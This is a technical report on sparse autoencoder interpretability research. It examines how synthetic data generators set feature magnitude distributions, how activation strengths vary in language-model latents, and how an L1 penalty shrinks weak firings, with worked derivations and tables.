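# Feature magnitude distributions and their effect on sparse dictionary recovery

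## Feature magnitude and how synthetic data set it

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that learn a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and write each vector in a data set as a weighted sum of a few of them. Neither the directions nor the weights are known in advance. Interpretability researchers apply these methods to neural networks. For each token of text, each layer of a language model produces an activation vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Researchers hope to break this vector into a modest number of directions that each stand for something a person could name, such as French text or a closing bracket. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reconstruct activation vectors from a few active units.

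Nobody has a list of the true directions in a language model, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Researchers therefore also train SAEs on synthetic activation vectors built from directions they choose. They must decide how many directions there are, how often each appears, which ones appear together, and how strongly each appears. Papers usually give the choice of strength only a line or a footnote, but it matters because weak appearances of a direction are harder to detect than strong ones, and a test in which every appearance has about the same strength will not reveal this difficulty.

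### The generative model

Here, a feature is a direction in activation space that contributes to the activation vector when it fires. Its magnitude, or firing strength, is the non-negative number that multiplies the direction on a given input. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that activations are sums of these scaled directions. It may not hold for everything in a real network, but synthetic data satisfy it by construction.

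An activation vector with 768 entries has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* how small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. When they trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important ones if all five were always active. When the features fired rarely, the network stored more of them along overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that when one feature fires, it also produces a little signal along the directions of others.

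Most synthetic data for SAEs follow one formula:

x = Σᵢ zᵢ cᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of feature i, zᵢ is 1 if the feature fires on this input and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the feature's magnitude. Some generators also add the same vector to the sum for every input.

The most elaborate published version comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. For each input their generator draws one Gaussian number per feature, with mild correlations between features, and sets zᵢ to 1 wherever that number exceeds a cut-off that gives feature i its intended firing probability. It then draws the strength separately:

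cᵢ = max(0, μᵢ + σᵢ εᵢ), where εᵢ is a standard normal draw

Each feature's strength follows a rectified Gaussian, in which μᵢ sets the typical strength, σᵢ sets the variation, and negative draws become zero. Finally, the generator imposes a hierarchy on about two thirds of the features. A child feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only where its parent, "dog", fires, and the generator multiplies the child's strength by the ratio of the parent's strength to the parent's mean. If "dog" fires at 20% above its mean, the strength drawn for "golden retriever" also increases by 20%.

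The benchmark counts a feature as firing whenever zᵢ is 1, even if the Gaussian draw was negative and the strength is therefore zero. No method could detect such a firing, since it doesn't change x. These firings almost never occur at the default settings, but they become important when σᵢ is large.

### Firing rate, mean strength and spread

A feature's activity has three properties that are easy to confuse: how often it fires, how strongly it fires on average, and how much its strength varies between firings. Three invented features, observed over 1,000 inputs, illustrate the differences.

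| Feature | Inputs on which it fires | Strength when it fires | Firing rate | Mean magnitude | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | always 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 40 | always 6 | 0.04 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 1 on half of them, 3 on the other half | 0.04 | 2 | 0.5 |

Magnitude spread in this report means the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a feature's magnitude divided by its mean, over the inputs on which the feature fires. This ratio does not depend on units, so it can be compared between a generator whose features fire at around 1 and one whose features fire at around 5.

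B fires a tenth as often as A and three times as strongly, but neither varies in strength. C has the same mean strength as A and the same firing rate as B, but its strength varies considerably. A histogram that pools the firings of several features can hide this difference. The pooled 440 firings of A and B have a coefficient of variation of 0.49, almost the same as C's, although neither feature's strength varies. The claim that "feature strengths vary widely" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that the strength of a single feature varies or only that features differ from each other.

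The spread of magnitudes matters because features interfere with one another. If the directions of features A, B and C lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. When A fires at 2, C fires at 1 and B is inactive, the projection of the activation vector on C's direction is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so C looks inactive by that measure. If C fires at 3 instead, the projection is 2 and C is easy to detect. This two-dimensional example exaggerates the effect. In SynthSAEBench, a feature's closest neighbour has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 on average, though about 34 features are active at once and their contributions add up.

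### The sparse autoencoder and its loss

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a list of latent activations, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a vector:

f = g(W(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Df + b

Each entry of f belongs to one latent, or hidden unit. The encoder computes a raw score for each latent by multiplying the latent's row of the matrix W by the input and adding its entry in the bias vector e. The activation function g then sets most of the scores to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂, and is the SAE's estimate of a direction dᵢ. The bias b shifts both the input and the output. The SAE's estimate of a magnitude cᵢ is the latent's activation times the length of its column, since doubling the column and halving the activation would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

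Training minimises a loss with up to three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f) + α L_aux

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S is a sparsity penalty with weight λ, and L_aux is an optional term that provides a training signal to latents that have stopped firing. In the classic design, g is the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero, and S is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, leaves scores above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its penalty depends on how many latents are active. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest scores on each input. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a batch, so the number of active latents averages k per input but can vary between inputs. The average number of active latents per input is the SAE's L0.

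Tests on synthetic data also often use Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE sums the loss over nested groups of latents, such as the first 128 and the first 512, each of which has to reconstruct the input by itself. This favours general features in the early latents. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time instead of using a separate encoder. At each step, it takes the latent whose decoder direction has the largest projection on what remains of the input, then subtracts that latent's contribution.

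Magnitude affects these procedures in several ways. Because the error is squared, missing a firing of strength 3 adds nine times as much error as missing one of strength 1, if no other active feature overlaps with it. An L1 penalty grows in proportion to each latent's activation. A threshold passes strong firings but can block weak ones, and TopK keeps a weak firing only if its raw score is among the k highest. These effects would matter little if each feature always fired at the same strength, because one threshold or correction would then work for all its firings.

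### What it means to recover a feature

With synthetic data, "recovering" a feature can mean finding its direction, identifying which inputs it fires on, or estimating how strongly it fires. Each has its own measures.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score how well an SAE recovers feature directions with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They pair decoder columns with true features one to one, choosing the pairs that maximize total absolute cosine similarity, and the MCC is the average of that similarity over the pairs. An MCC of 1 means that every pair lines up exactly. If the SAE has fewer latents than there are features, the unpaired features do not lower the score. The benchmark recommends 4,096 latents for its 16,384 features, which leaves 12,288 features out of the average. Other studies take each true feature's highest similarity with any decoder column, so a single column can count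 for more than one feature.

The benchmark scores firings by treating each latent as a yes-or-no test for the feature whose direction best matches the latent's decoder column. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature also fired. Recall is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent also fired. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. These scores don't depend on firing strength, so a latent activation of 0.01 counts as a full firing, and a missed firing counts the same whether its strength was 1 or 3.

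For strengths, the usual stand-in is explained variance:

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average vector. It measures error across the whole vector and does not attribute that error to individual features. SynthSAEBench has no measure that compares a latent's activation with the true magnitude of its feature, so researchers have to compute that comparison separately.

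An SAE can achieve one of these without the others, as the features in the example show. The decoder column for C can match C's direction exactly while a high threshold suppresses every firing of strength 1, which is half of C's firings. A latent can fire on exactly the right inputs but give 0.8 and 2.8 where the true strengths are 1 and 3, as happens under a penalty on activation size. If B never fires without A, a latent can fire exactly when B does while its decoder column also includes part of A's direction. Several latents with wrong directions can also add up to nearly the right vector, giving good reconstruction without recovering any single feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports good reconstruction with few true directions found for several common SAE designs.

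The scores can differ sharply even for one latent. If the latent for C misses every firing at 1, gets every firing at 3 right and has no false positives, its precision is 1, its recall 0.5 and its F1 score 0.67. Yet the missed firings hold only a tenth of C's summed squared strength (1 part against 9), so missing them would barely lower explained variance, despite the large drop in F1. The gap could grow with a wider spread of strengths.

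### Five published choices

Toy models with only a few features often fix every feature's magnitude at 1.0, which removes magnitude as a variable. Other generators vary it in quite different ways.

Elhage and colleagues drew each active feature's strength uniformly between 0 and 1. Their set-up differs slightly from the formula above, because the small network learns the feature directions during training and may give them different lengths. The different lengths rescale a feature's strength in activation space but do not change its coefficient of variation. In a side remark, they call the uniform distribution arbitrary and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would be just as natural.

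In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) study why many latents never fire. Their synthetic data have 100 features in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active on each input. They set each active feature's magnitude by taking the absolute value of a standard normal draw and adding 0.5, so no active feature has a magnitude below 0.5.

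Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and drew feature strengths from a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the strengths are Gaussian. They write the distribution as Log-Normal(0, 0.25) without stating whether 0.25 is the standard deviation or the variance of the logarithm. In common numerical libraries, the second parameter is the standard deviation, but the same paper uses the covariance as the second parameter of a Gaussian. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore either 0.25 or 0.5.

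SynthSAEBench gives each feature its own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The means run from 5.0 down to 4.0, and the standard deviations are drawn from a folded normal distribution, the absolute value of a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. In the published configuration of the standard model, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench-16k*, the frequent features have the higher means.

The figures in the last three columns below follow from these definitions by arithmetic.

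| Generator | Strength of a feature when it fires | Mean | Coefficient of variation | Firings below half the feature's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy models | constant 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | none |
| Elhage and colleagues | uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 25% |
| Simon and colleagues | half-normal plus 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.46 | 12% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, if 0.25 is the standard deviation of the logarithm | Log-Normal(0, 0.25) | 1.03 | 0.25 | 0.4% |
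| Korznikov and colleagues, if 0.25 is the variance of the logarithm | Log-Normal(0, 0.25) | 1.13 | 0.53 | 13% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, default settings before parent scaling | rectified Gaussian, own mean and spread for each feature | 4.0 to 5.0 | about 0.13 on average | under 1% |

Among the generators whose spread is certain, the oldest has the widest. The largest and most realistic benchmark has the narrowest spread apart from the constant case. The exponential distribution, which Elhage and colleagues mention as an alternative, would have a coefficient of variation of 1, well above every value in the table, and 39% of firings would be below half the mean.

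The coefficient of variation does not show how weak the weakest firings are. Simon and colleagues set a floor of 0.5, so their weakest firings reach 39% of the mean. Under the uniform distribution, one firing in eight is below a quarter of the mean, and some are close to zero. For a method that struggles with weak firings, uniform data is therefore much harder than the coefficients of 0.46 and 0.58 suggest.

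The benchmark's average coefficient of variation of 0.13 also covers features with different spreads. The folded normal gives about a tenth of the features a standard deviation below 0.1, which makes them nearly constant, and about one in fifty a standard deviation above 1.5, which makes their coefficient 0.3 or more. Parent scaling then widens the spread of the child features. If parent and child each have a coefficient of 0.13 and vary independently, the scaled child has a coefficient of about 0.18. If the scaling compounds at every step, a feature three levels below the root has a coefficient of about 0.26, still less than half that of the uniform distribution.

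All five choices give features nearly the same mean strength, so none of them contains a rare but powerful feature like B. The toy models, the half-normal data and the log-normal data each draw the strengths of all their features from a single distribution, and in SynthSAEBench the strongest mean is only a quarter higher than the weakest. (Elhage and colleagues give their features different importance, but that is a weight in the training loss and does not change how strongly a feature fires in the data.) Firing rates vary far more, by a factor of 800 between the most and least frequent features of SynthSAEBench and by a factor of about 20,000 in one of the two settings of Korznikov and colleagues.

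The firing rates are also better justified than the magnitudes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify their skewed firing rates by noting that word and concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. The closest empirical support for the magnitudes is the average length of the activation vectors, which is 28 in the benchmark and matches layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. This only loosely constrains the magnitudes of individual features. When feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of the vector is roughly the sum of the squared magnitudes, so 34 features firing at 4.8 give a length of 28, and so do 136 features firing at 2.4.

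## How much activation strength varies in language models

The length of an activation vector is little guide to the strengths of the features in it. The latents of SAEs trained on real models provide more direct evidence. Researchers can measure how strongly a latent activates on each token in a large sample of text and plot the values as a histogram. If latents match features even roughly, these histograms should help researchers identify which synthetic generator is closest to real data.

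As of October 2026, no published study appears to systematically fit a distribution to the non-zero activations of individual latents in a language model, or to report their typical coefficient of variation. Anyone with stored activations could compute the coefficient in a single pass. The published measurements are partial, and most are side results of other work.

### What researchers have measured

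*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports, as an anecdotal observation, that the activations of a latent often have several modes, or peaks, especially in early layers. It also describes how latents differ from one another. Across latents, the logarithm of the firing rate is roughly Gaussian, while the logarithm of the expected squared activation is closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Expected squared activation combines firing rate, mean strength and spread:

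E[f²] = firing rate × (mean strength)² × (1 + CV²)

The mean strength and coefficient of variation (CV) here cover only the inputs on which the latent fires. A latent can score highly because it fires often, fires strongly, or has a few very large activations. The Laplace shape therefore does not show how much any single latent's activation strength varies.

Mean activation strength differs between latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different random seeds. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. They scaled all decoder columns to length 1, so activations are comparable across latents. The stable group has a heavier tail of latents with high mean strength. Stable latents also fire more often,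 on an average of 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. These are group averages, but they weakly support SynthSAEBench's choice to give frequent features higher means, and they fit less well with generators that give every feature the same mean.

A few latents have activation distributions with two clear peaks. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for editing text so that it activates a chosen latent, uses 205 latents from public SAEs for Gemma and Llama models. It includes five with two peaks because earlier work had described such latents as particularly high quality. The set was picked by hand, so this proportion is not an estimate of how common two-peaked latents are.

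For photographs, *Biologically-inspired characterization of sparseness in natural images* (2017) used matching pursuit to break each image into about 2,048 edges and found that the edge strengths within an image follow a log-normal distribution. This is a loose precedent for log-normal synthetic data, because the fit pools all the edges in an image and so mixes differences between dictionary elements with variation in each element's own strength.

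Other studies of activation distributions in language models do not measure the strength of individual features. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) overlays Gaussian and Laplace curves on the distributions of raw hidden-state entries in Llama-3-8B. Each entry sums contributions from many features, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian for a wide range of feature strength distributions. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare activation distributions in SAEs and their base models, but their score measures how well different concepts separate.

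### An Arabic-script latent from weak to strong

In an early study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined what one latent responds to at each activation strength. They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activation vectors. They focused on a run with 4,096 latents, one of which fires on Arabic script. To check this, they scored each token by how much more likely its text would be in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole, then sorted the latent's firings by strength. The last column below shows their percentages divided by the base rate.

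| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Multiple of the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% | 1 |
| Latent barely active | 25% | about 190 |
| Latent active at any strength | 81% | about 620 |
| Latent above 5 | 98% | about 750 |

Almost all of this latent's strongest activations are on Arabic tokens, but three in four of its weakest are on other tokens. Even so, a token that barely activates the latent is about 190 times as likely to be Arabic as a token drawn at random. Ignoring activations below 5 would raise precision from 0.81 to 0.98, but it would miss every Arabic token that activates the latent more weakly.

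The histogram is also missing some firings that it should contain. In a random sample, the latent did not fire on five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and a different Arabic latent fired on exactly those tokens. A latent in the same SAE that responds to DNA sequences has a similar profile. All ten random examples above a strength of 6 were DNA, while its weaker firings were more mixed.

### What a weak firing could mean

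Weak activations may represent low intensity. A feature for anger might activate at 1 on mild irritation and at 8 on rage. If so, a method that misses weak activations would lose information. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model's predictions on Arabic text got worse, and the effect was larger where the latent had been more active. This is almost inevitable in a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation. The result shows that activation strength affects the output, but not that the model uses it to represent intensity.

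Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested the idea more directly on TopK SAEs for the small model SmolLM2 135M. They divided each latent's activations into deciles by strength. In their basic test, a judge sees four texts from one decile and one text on which the latent does not fire, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Human judges averaged 65% accuracy over 56 latents and 78% in the highest deciles. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, and for the most interpretable latents it was above 75% even in the low deciles.

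In a harder version, all five texts activate the latent, and the odd one comes from a different decile. If a latent were simply on or off for one concept, the deciles would look alike and accuracy would stay near chance, 20%. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, accuracy was 51% when four texts came from the top decile and the odd one from the bottom, but only about 13% with four weak texts and one strong one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both on-or-off and devoted to one concept. They also found no clear evidence of clean graded features, for which the task should be about equally hard in both directions. A plausible explanation for the below-chance result is that weakly activating texts are varied, so the one strong text looks the most typical and the judge picks another.

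Weak firings could also reflect the model's uncertainty. The first word of a quotation might be either Spanish or Portuguese, and features for both languages could be partly active until the next word shows which it is. A human labeller would count one of these activations as a false positive, even though it accurately reflects the text so far. The Arabic percentages are consistent with this explanation but don't distinguish it from the others. A direct test would check whether the latent's activation strength tracks the probability the model assigns to, for example, a Spanish continuation.

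Features can interfere with each other even when their activation strengths don't represent intensity or uncertainty. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.15 and the first fires at 20, it adds 3 to the projection on the second's direction. A latent that detects the second feature with a cut-off below 3 would then fire even when that feature is absent. This is more likely when magnitudes vary widely, because a strong firing of one feature can look like a weak firing of its neighbour.

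Finally, the SAE may have learned the latent badly. Suppose a latent's encoder responds with 1 to its own feature and 0.3 to an unrelated one. Even if both features always fire at strength 1, the histogram will have peaks at 0.3, 1 and 1.3 and look like one feature with several typical strengths. Bricken and colleagues offer some evidence that training accounts for part of the impurity. They trained a second language model on the same data with a different random seed. Its Arabic latent, whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the original's, was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. The difference could come from either the language model or the SAE, since both had changed.

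These explanations can all apply to the same latent. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that the mix differs between latents, since weak activations are nearly as recognisable as strong ones in the best latents but not in many others.

### From a latent's histogram to the true spread

Even a latent with exactly the right direction can give the wrong spread. Suppose a feature's strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a coefficient of variation of 1. If the encoder subtracts 0.5 from every strength and ReLU sets negative results to zero, 39% of the firings disappear and the rest are too small by 0.5. The loss can't be detected from a histogram of the remaining activations, which still has mean 1 and coefficient of variation 1, because an exponential distribution keeps its shape when its lower end is cut off and the rest is shifted down.

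A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 loses the same 39% of activations but does not change the strength of the rest. The remaining activations have a mean of 1.5 and a coefficient of variation of 0.67, so the feature's strength appears to vary less than it does. Shrinkage can make it appear to vary more. Feature C, from the earlier example, fires at 1 or 3 and has a coefficient of variation of 0.5. If an L1 penalty lowers these strengths to 0.8 and 2.8, the standard deviation stays the same but the mean falls, which raises the coefficient to 0.56. In a TopK SAE, the effective threshold changes from token to token depending on which other latents are active, so there is no single threshold to correct for.

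The length of the whole activation vector also varies. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models' vectors were longer when the model reasoned step by step than when it answered directly, with a sharp rise in length over roughly the last quarter of the layers. A latent's activations can therefore vary between tokens just because the whole vector is longer on some of them.

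If a feature's strength is the product of the vector's overall scale and the feature's relative strength, and the two vary independently, their coefficients combine as follows:

1 + CV² = (1 + CV²_scale)(1 + CV²_relative)

If relative strength and vector length vary independently, each with a coefficient of variation of 0.3, their product has a coefficient of variation of 0.43. It isn't obvious whether a synthetic generator should copy the figure for relative strength or the one for the product. Transformers usually rescale the vector before the next block reads it, which is a reason to prefer relative strength, but an SAE trained on raw activations has to reconstruct the product. Some researchers rescale every vector before training and others do not, so histograms from the two groups are not directly comparable. Simon and colleagues rescaled each token's vector before measuring outliers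 in real models, because differences in scale between tokens would otherwise have made the outliers look less severe.

### Massive activations

In some models, activation strength is concentrated in a single direction. Massive activations are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions. Early layers produce them, and they help to create attention sinks, which are tokens that other tokens attend to heavily. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the middle layers of ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

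This can make a poor reconstruction look almost perfect. If an SAE reconstructs the dominant direction nearly exactly, then

unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

where w is the dominant direction's share of the variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w is about 0.0011. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on this model explained 99.96% of the total variance and still left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The headline figure understated that error by a factor of about 890.

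The dominant direction also distorts the latents. A TopK SAE does not penalize large activations, so several latents that each point partly along this direction can add up to it while their other components cancel. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations were at least slightly aligned with it. Different training runs produce different sets of these latents. In the five worst-affected models, an average of between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random. Adding an L1 penalty discourages partly aligned latents, because they need larger activations to reconstruct the same direction. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the matched share of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error each changed by less than 1%.

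A component can account for most of the variance in a model's activations without having a wide magnitude distribution. Suppose a component appears on 1% of tokens, always at a strength of 1,000. Its variance over all tokens is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If everything else in the activations has a variance of 100, this component holds 99% of the total, yet its coefficient of variation when it fires is zero. A feature that also fires on 1% of tokens, but with exponentially distributed strengths averaging 1, has a coefficient of variation of 1 when it fires and a variance over all tokens of only about 0.02. The first component is easy to detect, and its large variance hides errors elsewhere. An SAE could miss many of the second feature's firings with almost no effect on explained variance.

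These cases also need different remedies. Subtracting the average vector removes an offset that is nearly the same on every token, like those Simon and colleagues studied, but it doesn't remove massive activations, which occur only on particular tokens. Leaving out the first token of each text cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan instead removed the direction from the activations, trained the SAE on what was left and then added the direction back, which reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing the same to an ordinary feature with a wide spread would remove the feature the SAE is supposed to find from the training data.

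## One feature under an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty lowers activations even in the easiest case, with a single feature, no interference and a decoder column that already points in the right direction. Wright and Sharkey (2024) calculated the size of this reduction, then tested the result on SAEs trained on a small language model. They called the effect feature suppression, though most later papers call it shrinkage.

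### The derivation

Suppose a feature fires at strength g and its latent responds with activation a. The reconstruction is then wrong by g − a along the feature's direction and exact in every other direction. Wright and Sharkey divide the squared error by d, the number of entries in the activation vector, and add a penalty with weight c:

loss = (g − a)²/d + c·a

A small increase in a reduces the first term at a rate of 2(g − a)/d and raises the second at a rate of c. The loss is lowest where the two rates are equal:

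2(g − a)/d = c, so a = g − cd/2

The latent's activation stays below g because the squared error is almost flat near its minimum. The last small increase toward g would barely improve the reconstruction, but it would add as much penalty as an equal increase from zero. If g is at or below cd/2, the best non-negative activation is zero, so the latent does not fire.

The result does not depend on the firing rate. If the feature fires on a share p of inputs and no other feature ever fires, the loss on the remaining inputs is zero. The average loss is then p times the expression above, which has the same minimum. A rare feature adds little reconstruction error to the average loss, but its L1 penalty is reduced in the same proportion.

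Wright and Sharkey fix the length of every decoder column at 1, so training cannot avoid the penalty by lengthening the columns. Their experiments used d = 512 and c = 0.002, so the formula predicts that the penalty reduces every firing by cd/2 = 0.512.

| True strength | Activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.488 | 51% |
| 3 | 2.488 | 17% |
| 10 | 9.488 | 5% |

Penalty weights from different papers can be compared only if their loss functions are known. If the squared error is not divided by d, the constant is λ/2, and Wright and Sharkey's settings correspond to λ = 1.024. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates shrinkage with λ = 1, which turns a strength of 1 into 0.5. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) halves the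 squared error, which makes the constant λ. At d = 512, a weight of 0.002 would remove 0.512 if the squared error is divided by d, 0.001 if it is not, and 0.002 if it is halved instead.

### A feature whose strength varies

Wright and Sharkey's example has one strength per feature and no bias terms. When a feature has several strengths, the encoder's bias matters. An encoder with a weight of 1 on the feature's direction and a bias of −cd/2 outputs ReLU(g − cd/2), which is optimal for every g. Without a bias, the latent could only multiply all strengths by the same number, and a single rescaling after training would restore them.

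Subtracting a constant changes the ratios between strengths. Two features that fire at 10 and 1 have a ratio of 10 to 1 in the data and about 19 to 1 in the SAE. Within feature C, strengths of 1 and 3 become 0.488 and 2.488, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Multiplying both by 1.24, the multiplier that minimises C's squared error, gives 0.60 and 3.08, so the weak firings are still 40% too low and the strong ones are now slightly too high. Adding 0.512 back instead of rescaling would correct both, but only if it happened after the latent had switched on. Adding it to the encoder's bias would also let the latent respond to small amounts of interference.

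Shrinkage does not change the order of the surviving firings, so a list of the texts that activate a latent most strongly looks the same with or without it. Firings below the cut-off are set to zero, so no multiplier can recover them.

The number of firings that disappear depends on the shape of the strength distribution. Suppose the penalty removes a fifth of the mean strength in each synthetic data set. The uniform distribution of Elhage and colleagues would lose 10% of its firings, and an exponential distribution would lose 18%. The constant and half-normal generators would lose none, and SynthSAEBench at its default settings would lose almost none. An L1 penalty can therefore look like harmless rescaling on some benchmarks and delete a noticeable part of the signal on others.

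### The same problem in regression

Statisticians know this behaviour from the lasso, the subject of Tibshirani's *Regression Shrinkage and Selection* (1996). Linear regression predicts a response as a weighted sum of known variables. The lasso adds an L1 penalty on the weights, which sets many of them to zero. When an SAE's dictionary is fixed, finding the latent activations for each activation vector is a separate lasso problem: the vector is the response, the decoder columns are the variables and the latent activations are the weights. Chaudhry and colleagues describe SAE training as an amortised version of the lasso, because the encoder learns to predict the solutions in a single pass instead of solving each problem separately.

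When the variables are perpendicular to each other, the lasso applies soft thresholding, which subtracts a constant from the size of every weight and sets the small ones to zero, exactly as in the one-feature case. Hard thresholding, which a JumpReLU latent resembles, sets small weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Penalizing squared activations instead, by replacing c·a with c·a² in the loss, would give a = g/(1 + cd), which shrinks every strength by the same factor. A single multiplier could then correct every activation, but the penalty would not produce sparsity because it would never shrink an activation to zero.

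Overlap between directions changes the constant. If two latents are active together and their columns have a cosine similarity of ρ, the exact lasso solution subtracts cd/(2(1 + ρ)) from each activation. With Wright and Sharkey's settings, that is 0.445 at ρ = 0.15 and 0.602 at ρ = −0.15. The one-feature formula is a good approximation only when interference is small, as Wright and Sharkey state.

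The usual remedy for shrinkage in regression is to let the lasso choose the variables and then re-estimate their weights without a penalty. Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, showed that the refit has a smaller bias than the lasso and converges at least as fast, even when the lasso has missed some relevant variables. Their intuition is that the lasso leaves out only variables with relatively small weights. In an SAE, those small weights are the weak firings, and a refit cannot restore them. The relaxed lasso undoes the shrinkage by an adjustable amount, and *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) compares it with other methods.

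Researchers can apply the same refit to a trained SAE. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fixes the decoder and the set of active latents on each input, then searches for the non-negative activations that minimise squared error. This tended to raise the activations of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a toy network with 32 features in 8 dimensions and feature strengths uniform between 0 and 1. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the rest. For an L1 SAE with about four active latents per input, the refit raised activations by 22.5% on average and removed 91.2% of the squared error. For a TopK SAE, average activation fell by only 0.05%.

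The rise in activations is good evidence of shrinkage. But the 91.2% overstates how much of the error is due to shrinkage, because refitting also removed 64.8% of the TopK SAE's error without changing its average activation strength. In both cases, much of the improvement could come from correcting individual activations that were too high or too low for other reasons.

The rise is also larger than the one-feature formula suggests. Bal's penalty weight of 0.1 implies that a constant 0.05 is subtracted from the activation, which is about a tenth of the average feature strength if the network stores features at roughly unit length. A rise of about 11% would offset this. One plausible reason for the larger rise is that only about one represented feature is active per input on average, while the SAE uses four latents. Each latent then has a smaller activation, so a fixed subtraction removes a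 larger share of it.

### The experiment on Pythia-70m

Wright and Sharkey trained one SAE with 2,048 latents on the output of each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, using six passes over 100 million tokens of web text. They first compared the norm, or length, of each reconstruction with that of its input, because reconstructions should be too short if the penalty shrinks activations. In every layer but the last, reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the input norm.

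They then gave each latent a learned multiplier and trained the multipliers and decoder together on the same text, without the penalty. They kept the encoder frozen, so each latent fired on the same tokens as before. The table shows their results by layer, with the error reduction calculated from their before-and-after figures.

| Layer | Active latents per token | Norm ratio before | Norm ratio after | Reduction in squared error |
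|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 3% |
| 2 | 17 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 3 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 4 | 39 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 10% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 6 | 81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12% |

Averaged over layers, squared error fell by 8.76% and the perplexity gap by 24.11%. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, and the gap is the increase in perplexity when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's own activations. Training the original SAE for longer, with the penalty still in place, reduced the error and the gap by only 0.2% and 0.5%, so extra training does not explain the gain. Multipliers alone reduced them by 6.0% and 15.6%, about two thirds of the full effect. The rest came from letting the decoder's columns and bias change.

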